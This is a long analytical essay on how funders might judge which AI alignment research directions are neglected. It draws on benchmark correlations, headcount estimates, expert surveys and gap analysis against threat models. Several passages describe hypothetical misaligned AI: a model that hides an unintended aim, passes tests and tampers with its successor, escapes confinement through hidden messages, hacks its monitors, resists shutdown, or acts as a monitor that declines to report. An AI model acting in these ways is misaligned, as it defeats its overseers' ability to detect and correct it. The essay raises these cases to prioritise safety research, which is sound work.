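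A high correlation suggests that a funder should give unlabelled capabilities work some weight on that problem. TruthfulQA scores would probably have risen even without truthfulness researchers. The low and negative correlations suggest that general progress does little to improve resistance to jailbreaks and may make sycophancy worse, so labelled researchers probably do a larger share of the useful work on those two problems.

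However, a correlation can't be used directly as a weight. It compares models and doesn't measure how many people worked on them, so a correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that a capabilities researcher does 80 per cent as much for truthfulness as a truthfulness researcher. It also can't be used to weight other unlabelled research, such as academic work on adversarial examples, which may improve robustness without raising general capability. Ren and colleagues didn't cover transparency, so their results leave out most of interpretability.

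The result can also depend on how a benchmark is scored. For instance, Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 when they used the Brier score, which also rewards accurate answers, but 0.20 when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same sensitivity in newer tests of AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a recorded series of an agent's actions was unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested nine models, and fell to 0.16 as they increased the number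 to 20. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their less extreme correlations could also change with a different selection.

The label on a benchmark isn't always a good guide to what it measures, either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks which claimed to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, so work to raise this score could easily be counted as safety research while mostly improving reasoning.

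Other recent work supports the view that more capable AI isn't always safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict. Part of the negative trend between capability and safety comes from what safety tests measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may do worse than GPT-2 on a safety test because only GPT-5 is able to help design a weapon.

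These results also raise doubts about giving labelled research full weight. Ren and colleagues argue that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, and that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety to appeal to grantmakers. If only half of the labelled work in areas A and B helped with the problem, the ranking would reverse at a weight of about 1.05 per cent instead of 2.1.

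### More than 500 people on iterative alignment

Iterative alignment is currently the hardest case. Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 FTEs includes company training teams. Some of these teams would call their work alignment and others would call it product development, so even the number of FTEs with a safety label is unclear.

Iterative alignment is among the most crowded agendas in the field when counted at full weight. It has 50 effective FTEs at a weight of 10 per cent and 5 at 1 per cent. Arb Research gives the same range, 5 to 50 FTEs, for AI control, which many funders would consider a small agenda.

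The right weight depends on which problem the funder has in mind. These teams spend a lot of effort on getting models to refuse dangerous requests, and their work should count nearly in full toward that problem. If the funder worries that a capable model might hide its real aims during training, the weight depends on whether they accept the assumptions behind iterative alignment. According to Arb Research, these include that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. A funder who rejects those assumptions could reasonably give the work a weight close to zero on deception, while one who accepts them may think the agenda is most of what alignment requires.

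Data on existing models can answer some narrower questions. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in their base models. The extra training that turns a base model into a chat model therefore seems to have made calibration worse, at least in the models of that time. But its effects on calibration are weak evidence of its effects on deception, and a single weight for all 500 people would hide the difference between the two.

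Whatever weight this work is given, Critch's argument applies to most of it. A charitable funder would therefore probably do more by paying for the parts that companies have little reason to fund, such as tests of whether good behaviour in training persists when a model believes nobody is watching.

### Estimating the weight

Few experts could say confidently whether a weight is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. They may find it easier to estimate what share of the useful work in an area came from unlabelled researchers. When A and B tie, 42 of A's 62 effective FTEs, or about two thirds, are unlabelled. The funder can therefore ask experts whether unlabelled researchers have done more than that share of the useful work in A. If so, B is more neglected.

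In 2020, for example, Critch estimated that about half of worldwide progress in agent foundations came from one labelled organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If he is right, unlabelled researchers contributed at most about half. His estimate is one person's judgment, but it is easier to check than a weight, because other experts can name the results they think mattered and look up who produced them.

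Citations between the two literatures offer an easier check. An analyst could take the labelled papers in an area, pick out the references that supply a method or result the paper relies on, and work out what share are to unlabelled research. Counting every reference would make the share too high, because authors also cite work out of courtesy or to give background. Missing papers would also bias the share. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write a paper deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. If someone uses an idea but never writes it up, there is no citation to count.

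Measuring how much labelled researchers reuse methods from unlabelled research comes closer to what the funder wants to know. Suppose labelled researchers in area A rely on ten techniques, of which the 2,000 unlabelled researchers invented four and the 20 labelled researchers invented six. That is 0.002 techniques per unlabelled researcher and 0.3 per labelled researcher, so each unlabelled researcher would count as about 0.7 per cent of a labelled one. Area A would still be the more neglected area. The calculation treats all ten techniques as equally valuable and assumes that the two groups were always about this size. It also misses recent inventions that nobody has had time to adopt.

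The most direct method is to have experts rate a random sample of unlabelled papers. The funder could mix in some labelled papers, remove the authors' names, and ask how much each paper helps with a specific alignment problem. The sample has to be large because useful papers may be rare. If raters find 2 papers in 200 that are as useful as a typical labelled one, the weight is about 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, which includes the weight at which A and B are equally neglected. Finding 20 in 2,000 would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent, which is enough to rank A as more neglected. A language model could screen the papers first, but its classification errors would matter a great deal because so few of the papers are relevant.

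Raters' scores will also depend on their views about alignment. Someone who shares Shlegeris's view will give low scores to papers that someone who shares Leech's would consider useful, so the funder should recruit raters with each view and report the two groups' ratings separately. If one group's ratings imply a weight of 0.5 per cent and the other's imply 10 per cent, reading more papers will not settle which area is more neglected, because the groups disagree about what it would take to align an advanced AI system.

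## Asking researchers which directions are undervalued

People who work on alignment may know that a three-person agenda is close to a useful result, or that a fifty-person one has stalled, long before any change appears in headcounts or grant databases. Surveys are meant to collect this knowledge, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### The IAPS survey

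*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank IAPS, reports a survey of 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The team drew its first list of areas from recent literature and refined it with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and about one in ten took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics.

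Each respondent chose one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know. They made 546 assessments in total, about ten per person and five per area.

Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

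| Rank | Area | Ratings | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models scale | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
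| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 3 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Testing and monitoring ranked highest, and the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn ranked lowest. The order near the top depends on very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and five ratings per area can't support much more than that.

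The ratings also varied much more in some areas than in others. The variance, averaged over the two questions, was 0.29 for detecting hidden capabilities and 2.80 for verifiable architectures, out of a possible maximum of a little over 4.

### Whether the survey measured neglect

O'Brien and colleagues call their top areas "undercapitalized relative to risk", but they did not ask respondents how much money or how many people an area had, or whether it needed more. Their main evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured these areas named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck. Yet evaluations received 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024, according to the breakdown described earlier. Some of the top areas may therefore have been among the best funded when the survey began.

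The tractability question partly captures neglect, though indirectly, because it asks about a fixed sum. Ten million dollars over two years would double the budget of an area that receives $5 million a year, but would add only 5 per cent to one that receives $100 million. Under logarithmic returns with equal k, the first area would gain k ln 2 and the second k ln 1.05, about a fourteenth as much. A respondent who knew the budgets and took the question literally would already have allowed for neglect, so a funder who divided the score by headcount would count neglect twice. Respondents may instead have considered only whether the problem was solvable, which would leave neglect out, and the published answers don't show which approach they took.

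To find neglected areas with a survey like this, a funder would need to add an estimate of the effort each area already receives. The funder would also have to ask about tractability in terms of a proportional change in effort, such as how much of the problem would be solved if current effort doubled.

The answers would also need better units, because a 4 on an agreement scale doesn't mean twice as much good as a 2. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, while Stephen McAleese's headcounts run from 1 to 122 FTE, so dividing the scores by headcount would produce a ranking that mostly reflected headcount. Respondents could instead estimate a quantity, such as the share of catastrophic risk that a solution would remove.

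### Important, deserving more effort, or underrated

A researcher can think a direction is extremely important and still believe it has enough people. When an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, the most popular answer, with six votes, was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Two of the experts were against it. Four named black-box evaluations, which test a model through its outward behaviour. But two interviewees, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, thought black-box evaluations were getting too little work relative to mechanistic interpretability.

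Asking experts about cost-effectiveness rather than importance also changes how they rank priorities. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had more than 20 experts identify and rank priorities for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first for importance. A shared collection of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance.

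In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk rated whether various risks should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, although many attendees considered it a grave danger.

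That wording is closer to what a funder wants to know, but still ambiguous. One commenter suspected that some attendees voted for more of everything because they assumed the total could grow, while others assumed a fixed total and felt obliged to mark something down. Only 15 per cent of respondents put technical AI safety research among their three priorities for significant new investment. The survey did not list individual alignment agendas, so this figure can't show which of them respondents considered undervalued.

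The word "neglected" causes similar confusion. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. The statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering split community respondents more than any other, with a standard deviation of 3.1 on a scale from −5 to +5. People who agreed tended to compare current effort with the moral stakes, and people who disagreed compared it with how much most people care about the subject, so the two groups could have agreed on every fact. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* includes notes beside some other statements asking respondents to think about where the next dollar is best spent, not overall importance.

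A respondent who calls a research direction "underrated" is comparing their own opinion of it with the one they attribute to everybody else. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop collected both opinions from about 125 alignment researchers in a survey for AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). They recruited nearly all the respondents through a LessWrong post and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Roughly 40 per cent of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18 per cent were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

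Respondents used five-point scales to rate how promising they found several groups of research directions from an earlier edition of Arb Research's annual review. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by practical methods such as fine-tuning and removing deception, then plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, and finally theoretical work. They also accurately predicted how the community would rate these groups.

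The survey found no direction that many respondents favoured privately while believing that few others did, at least among groups of directions this broad. If respondents had rated theory at 4 on average but predicted a 2, for example, a funder could have used that finding immediately. The survey's method can detect such gaps, because respondents did mispredict each other on other topics. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought that their colleagues did.

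Respondents also generally thought that alignment research was not on track and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly. Berg and colleagues take this as support for pursuing neglected approaches, which is AE Studio's own line of work. These answers are a reason to look for new directions, but they don't identify any.

### Dividing 100 researchers

A survey can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking each respondent to divide 100 researchers among a list of directions. The total is fixed, so giving more to one direction means giving less to another, and respondents don't need to know how many people work on each direction today.

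The answers can also be used in the formula for marginal value. When marginal returns are equal across directions, each direction's share of researchers is proportional to Bk, its importance times its tractability. A respondent's ideal share is therefore an estimate of Bk, and dividing it by the direction's actual share gives a relative marginal value.

Suppose respondents give interpretability 20 researchers on average and AI control 10. In McAleese's count, interpretability has about 20 per cent of technical FTEs and control has 1.8 per cent. The ratio of ideal to actual share is about 1 for interpretability and 5.5 for control, so an extra researcher would do over five times as much good in control. This result depends on the accuracy of the headcount. If control has 21 FTEs instead of 11, as in the earlier example, its ratio falls to just under 3.

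### Respondents who favour their own field

Researchers tend to think well of the field they chose. The IAPS survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias. They asked people to rate areas in their own field, partly in the hope that any bias would raise every score by a similar amount. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, as one would expect from people judging their own specialities. The bias can't be overwhelming, though, because the people who chose to rate the theory of deep learning gave it some of the lowest scores in the survey.

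Recording each respondent's field makes it possible to test for bias toward one's own field. The questionnaire in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) collects respondents' main and secondary research areas and how much they collaborate with each area. Analysts could use such data to compare insiders' answers with outsiders'. If interpretability researchers would give their own field 30 of the 100 researchers and everyone else would give it 15, bias may explain part of the gap. But insiders may also know more about the field, or may have entered it because they had good reasons to think it valuable. A cautious funder can repeat the ranking using only outsiders' answers. If a direction stays near the top, its own researchers' enthusiasm can't explain its rank.

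Respondents and survey designers may also have money at stake. In Gekker and colleagues' ranking, specifications for testing AI security through simulated attacks came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and two of the three co-founded it and own shares. They disclosed this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that it had affected the results. Anyone surveying alignment researchers could at least publish how each respondent's employer and funders relate to the directions that respondent rated.

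### Crowded fields and obscure directions

A survey sent to people who have written safety papers will get most of its responses from the largest fields. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 35 per cent were on interpretability, 19 per cent on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 per cent on alignment training. If each field's share of authors is close to its share of papers, about 72 per cent of a random sample of authors would come from these three fields.

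Own-field bias distorts the average more when one field supplies many of the respondents. Suppose 35 of 100 respondents work on interpretability and allocate 30 researchers to it, while the other 65 allocate 15. The average is about 20. If the analyst instead averages within each of ten fields and then weights the fields equally, the result is 16.5. But with equal weights, a field of three people counts as much as a field of three hundred, and splitting a field in two doubles its influence. Reporting both averages would show whether the choice matters.

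CaML's polls show how much the sample can matter. CaML asked respondents whether an extra dollar would do more good preventing astronomical-scale suffering than preventing existential catastrophe. A panel of 14 researchers leaned towards agreeing (+1.2), while the wider community leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). By one commenter's count, about half the panel worked mainly on suffering or non-human welfare. Similar doubts apply to the 2026 summit survey. One critic said its organisers had drawn attendees largely from a like-minded cluster that represents perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI risk.

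Inviting experts evenly across research areas doesn't ensure that every area gets enough ratings. O'Brien and colleagues invited experts fairly evenly across their categories and later contacted 45 more people to fill gaps, yet some areas received 16 ratings and others two or fewer. The 29 areas they dropped include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Some of these areas have many researchers who didn't reply. But an area that almost nobody studies would also drop out of the ranking, and that is the kind of area funders looking for neglected work most want to find. Respondents also proposed 16 directions that weren't on the list.

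One remedy is to keep recruiting, and to pay people if necessary, until every area has a minimum number of ratings. This won't be possible for a direction with only three specialists in the world, but a survey can give researchers from neighbouring fields a short description of the direction and the best arguments for and against it. The survey should also report how many people answered "don't know", because a high number suggests that a direction is obscure. CaML's polls didn't separate people who were uncertain from those who were neutral.

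Respondents can also inform each other. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. A similar survey of research directions would let the few people who understand an obscure agenda explain it to the other respondents before the final round. The analyst should keep the first-round answers, since a later change could reflect either a good argument or a wish to conform.

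### When the average hides a minority

Suppose ten experts each divide 100 researchers among many directions. All ten assign 10 researchers to direction X. Three assign 25 to direction Y, and the other seven assign none to it.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 7.5 |
| Median | 10 | 0 |
| Mean of the three highest answers | 10 | 25 |

X has the higher mean, but Y has the higher upper tail. If X and Y each have 2 per cent of today's researchers, X's relative marginal value is 5. Y's is 12.5 if the three enthusiasts are right and zero if the seven sceptics are. A funder who gives the enthusiasts a 30 per cent chance of being right should expect a value of 3.75 from Y, and would therefore do better to fund X.

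This changes if a small grant could show who is right. The funder could then try Y, expand it if it works and switch to X if it doesn't. The expected value of each later researcher would be 0.3 × 12.5 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.25, compared with 5 for funding X from the start. If the trial is cheap enough, Y, the minority's favourite, is worth testing even though X has the higher average estimate.

Processes that aim for agreement tend to lose directions that only a minority of researchers rate highly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was circulated as a draft and revised several times to express points of broad consensus. This helps show governments what most researchers accept, but a direction that three people in ten consider outstanding might be left out.

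The summit survey's average of −0.14 on misaligned AI combines two groups that disagreed. Attendees who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for the problem, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. A funder with a firm view on timing would learn more from the group that shares that view than from the overall average.

The highest ratings can also mislead. The researchers who rate a direction highly may all work on it, and a direction with 16 raters has more chances of receiving one very high score than a direction with three. It is safer to compare directions by their share of high ratings than by their single highest rating, and to check which fields the high ratings came from.

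In the IAPS results, for example, detecting hidden capabilities ranked 6th and verifiable architectures ranked 45th, but verifiable architectures received a larger share of top marks for both importance and tractability. For importance, seven or eight of 12 raters gave verifiable architectures a 5, compared with seven of 16 for detecting hidden capabilities. For tractability, the numbers were five of 12 and four of 16. Verifiable architectures had a lower average because several other raters gave it a 1 or a 2. Readers can work out these counts from the published averages and variances, but O'Brien and colleagues published variances for only 15 areas, so the same check isn't possible for the other 61.

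## Comparing current research with the ways AI could fail

Gap analysis starts from a possible harm. The analyst describes how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, works out what would have to go right to prevent it, and checks whether anyone is working on each of those things. This can reveal a problem that has no researchers, papers or advocates. Surveys are likely to miss such a problem because respondents mostly rate the research directions on the questionnaire, and a problem that nobody has thought of studying is unlikely to be listed.

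### From a threat model to a list of gaps

The analyst begins with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm comes about. "The AI becomes misaligned and takes over" is too vague to show which research would help. Suppose an AI company plans to have a model do much of the work of training its successor. The analyst might write that training gives the model an aim the company didn't intend, that the model behaves well in every test, that it then uses its access to tamper with its successor, and that staff discover this too late to undo it.

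The next task is to work out what would prevent each step and which agendas could help.

| Step in the threat model | What would prevent it | Agendas that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The model acquires an unintended aim | training that reliably gives it the intended aim | reinforcement learning safety, iterative alignment |
| Tests don't reveal the aim | tests that the model can't fool | lie detectors, sandbagging tests |
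| The model tampers with its successor | monitoring, and limits on what the model can change | AI control, chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Staff can't undo the damage | models that let people correct them or shut them down | corrigibility |

Finally, the analyst judges whether the research on each step is adequate, which is the hardest part. A step with many researchers can still be a gap if their methods don't work. A step with none may not need any if safeguards at another step are reliable, because the harm happens only if every step does. Suppose the four steps have chances of 50, 40, 50 and 80 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

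> 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08

or 8 per cent. Halving any one of the four chances halves the total, so the step with the fewest researchers isn't automatically the best one to fund. The funder should ask which chance an extra researcher could reduce by the largest proportion.

The probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe add up instead. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon, the total is about 11 per cent. Stopping every model from tampering with its successor would still leave that 3 per cent. A funder therefore has to cover every serious route, but not every step of each one.

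### Thirteen problems and about 70 agendas

*Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, matches the research agendas in Arb Research's annual review to 13 problems. The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), in which the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, explains how his own proposal, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each one. Several of the problems concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

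| Problem | What could go wrong | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise | a goal learned in training produces unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | people approve harmful actions | 26 |
| Values are fragile and hard to specify | a small error in describing what people want has catastrophic results | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | the AI disables or exploits the programs that monitor it | 13 |
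| Instrumental convergence | almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gain resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | the AI sends hidden messages or tricks people into helping it | 8 |
| Corrigibility is unnatural | an AI pursuing a goal resists shutdown or modification | 6 |
| Preventing catastrophe fairly | the people who prevent a catastrophe gain too much power | 4 |
| Humanlike minds may be unsafe | an AI that thinks like a person does harm, as people do | 3 |
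| Humans can't bargain with superintelligence as equals | negotiation fails to protect human interests | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy unsafe AI first | competition defeats one developer's caution | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may need dangerous capabilities | the means of protection is itself a threat | 1 |
| Preventing catastrophe may need incomprehensibly complex plans | people can't check the plan they depend on | 0 |

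The counts add up to 128 assignments, and the three largest make up 62 per cent of them.

Goal misgeneralisation could occur when a robot learns to fetch a cup that always stands at the end of a corridor. The robot may have learned to fetch cups or to go to the end of corridors, and its trainers can't tell which until somebody moves the cup. Dalrymple argues that tests on some situations can never rule out failure in others. He would instead use mathematical proofs that cover every situation in a model of the world, or at least put a limit on the probability of failure.

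Training usually rewards what people approve of, so it may reward a persuasive wrong answer if supervisors can't tell it from a correct one. Corrigibility is difficult because an AI that is trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off first, whatever the task is.

No research agenda addresses the problem of checking an AI's plan for what Dalrymple calls a pivotal process, a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. For example, an AI might propose a plan to secure the world's computer networks by making millions of changes. Nobody could read the whole plan, so nobody would know whether one of the changes gave the AI a way in.

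### Why the counts don't measure effort

Counting the agendas matched to each problem gives every agenda equal weight, although they vary greatly in size. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 FTEs work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, while Arb Research estimates over 500 for iterative alignment. If the 29 agendas on misgeneralisation had five researchers each and the six on corrigibility had 30 each, corrigibility would have more researchers, 180 compared with 145.

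Published work is just as uneven. Arb Research lists 57 outputs in its miscellaneous category of attacks on current models and two for Scientist AI, which aims to build systems that model the world without acting in it.

One agenda can also count towards several problems. Guaranteed-Safe AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system produces, appears under five: fragile values, misgeneralisation, deceived supervisors, bargaining and escape. If it had 20 researchers, someone who added up the staff for each problem would count them as 100. There are 128 assignments of agendas to problems and about 70 agendas, so the average agenda appears nearly twice.

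Corrigibility may therefore receive much less effort than the number of agendas suggests. Two of the six mainly study something else. One would fit AI systems to roles in human institutions, and the other treats cultures, markets and similar processes as things to align. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility. He could be right even though six agendas might help with the problem.

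The assignments also assume success. *Methodology* describes them as a best guess about which problems each agenda would affect "if it succeeded". Suppose each of the 29 agendas on misgeneralisation has a 3 per cent chance of solving it, and each of the six on corrigibility has a 15 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one agenda succeeds is

> misgeneralisation: 1 − 0.97²⁹ ≈ 59 per cent
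>
> corrigibility: 1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62 per cent

The problem addressed by six agendas would be slightly more likely to be solved than the one addressed by 29. In practice the agendas' chances of success aren't independent, because many rely on the same assumptions. If ten of the 29 work only when a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, all ten could fail together.

Some assignments of research agendas to problems are debatable. Arb Research matches weak-to-strong generalisation only with the hacking of software supervisors, although better supervision of stronger models might also help people avoid being fooled. A disputed assignment matters far more for a problem with no agendas than for one with 26.

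Dalrymple's own list includes a proposal for dealing with incomprehensible plans. People would check a formal description of the world and of what the plan must achieve, which should be much simpler than the plan. Software would then check a proof that the plan meets the description. This is very close to the aim of Guaranteed-Safe AI, and Arb Research names Dalrymple among the people working on that agenda. Assigning that agenda to this problem would raise the count from zero to one.

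A count of one wouldn't mean that the problem was being handled well. When a commenter doubted that the proofs were feasible, Dalrymple replied that he didn't expect existing checking methods to scale well. He thought the hard part was building a suitable framework for modelling the world, so a funder who wants to help might start there.

### Starting from the risks

Arb Research began with research agendas and asked which problems they might help with. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead began by identifying four areas of risk, grouped by the kind of response they need, and then chose mitigations.

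| Risk area | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | a hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | test for dangerous capabilities, restrict access, monitor use, protect the model from theft |
| Misalignment | an AI gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong | improve oversight and training, then monitor the model and limit its access in case they fail |
| Mistakes | an AI overloads a power line that it didn't know needed repair | ordinary safety engineering |
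| Structural risks | many people and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | new norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues chose mitigations to cover misuse and misalignment, so their plan shows no gaps in those two areas. A funder looking for gaps has to look at the risks they left out. They left out AI mistakes because they expected normal engineering practice to make severe harm from them much less likely. They left out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often one that a single developer can't provide.

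Shah and colleagues also postponed work on goals that drift over time and on new dangers from superintelligence. Their approach assumes that AI capabilities won't make large sudden jumps, which should leave time to notice new problems. They thought powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that fit into current training. These choices are sensible for a company, but they leave gaps that other funders could fill. Shah and colleagues name agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods as longer-term research worth supporting. Structural risks may be another gap, which is consistent with Delaney and colleagues finding no company papers on multi-agent safety.

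The paper also offers a way to judge whether coverage is adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An analyst can write out the argument for a future model and mark each claim that nobody can yet support. Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that could address misalignment:

- **Inability.** The model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. They considered this appropriate for the models of early 2025 but expected that it might soon stop applying.
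- **Supervision.** People would notice harmful behaviour and stop it. This fails if the AI systems doing the monitoring are themselves misaligned and choose not to report what they see.
- **Incentives.** Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it. Misgeneralisation undermines this argument, because nobody knows how to show that training covered enough situations.
- **Understanding.** Researchers know how the model works well enough to certify that its outputs are safe. Shah and colleagues considered the field far from being able to make this argument.

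This comparison reveals much more specific gaps than the table of 13 problems. For example, "Goals misgeneralise" has 29 agendas, but a funder who wants to support an incentives argument needs a way to measure whether training covered enough situations. The funder can check how many of the 29 agendas address that, and there may be very few.

A judgement that every approach is inadequate is less useful for choosing between agendas. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, adapted from a note for the French administration, describes AI companies' current approaches as unsatisfactory and says it is too early to tell how well "guaranteed safe" approaches will work. That may be a good reason to spend more on alignment, but it doesn't show which problem to fund.

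A review can cover much less than its summary suggests. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected work across AI safety and governance. According to its executive summary, the report reviews 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations. Dickens explains that he reviewed the landscape of only two areas: advocacy to reduce existential risk from AI, and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals.

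He set technical research aside because it was better funded and because people with more expertise were already looking for neglected ideas there. He also said he had not seriously tried to compare the amount of research with the amount of policy work and advocacy. His report recommends no alignment agendas, but he hadn't looked for neglected ones, so this isn't evidence that none exist.

The report is more useful on adoption by AI companies, a step that many alignment researchers leave out of their threat models. A safety method prevents harm only if companies use it, and Dickens argues that too few people are trying to get governments to require them to. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that if one company protects its models against misuse and another doesn't, an attacker can use the unprotected ones.

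### When an empty cell is a real gap

Some problems have few research agendas because their solutions aren't technical. Arb Research found only three agendas for the danger that someone else will deploy unsafe AI first, and one for the danger that preventing a catastrophe will require dangerous capabilities. Dalrymple's proposed solutions to these two problems are limits on computing power, monitoring to enforce them, and international agreement. Arb Research excludes policy from its review, so neither count includes work on treaties. Before concluding that such a problem is neglected, a funder should check a list of governance organisations like McAleese's.

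Other cells are empty because the problem is badly posed. The row on incomprehensible plans is based on the assumption that somebody will need a pivotal process. Researchers who expect many companies to make AI safe through gradual improvements may never have one grand plan to check. The row also overlaps with deceived supervisors, since people need to check a complex plan partly because an AI might have hidden something in it. Shah and colleagues describe a method in which two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's work and explain them to a human judge. If that worked, it would help with both problems, although a table might list it under only one.

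A problem can also be badly posed when its goal makes no sense in some cases. Dalrymple wanted the process for preventing a catastrophe to come as close as possible to a fair improvement for everyone, judged partly by each person's own values. A commenter asked what this would mean if a few fanatics wanted heretics to suffer. Relieving a heretic's pain would make the fanatics worse off by their own values, so it wouldn't count as an improvement for everyone. Hiring more researchers wouldn't help until somebody redefined the goal. A funder can check for this flaw by asking what result would count as progress.

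Work can also be premature. If researchers need to experiment on a kind of AI system that doesn't exist yet, waiting may do little harm. But if the problem needs ten years of theory, a funder who waits for the system to appear will start too late. Shah and colleagues recognise that early research may turn out to be unnecessary, but they don't consider it acceptable to wait for conclusive evidence when the possible harms are severe.

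An empty cell is more likely to be a real gap if the problem is technical, clearly defined and ready to study. *Simplifying Corrigibility* gives a possible example by separating two problems that people often combine: stopping an AI from resisting shutdown, and safe exploration, which here means getting the AI to prefer actions with small, reversible effects. It argues that the first is hard to reconcile with pursuing a goal but the second is not, because the goal can directly include a preference for outcomes close to the starting point.

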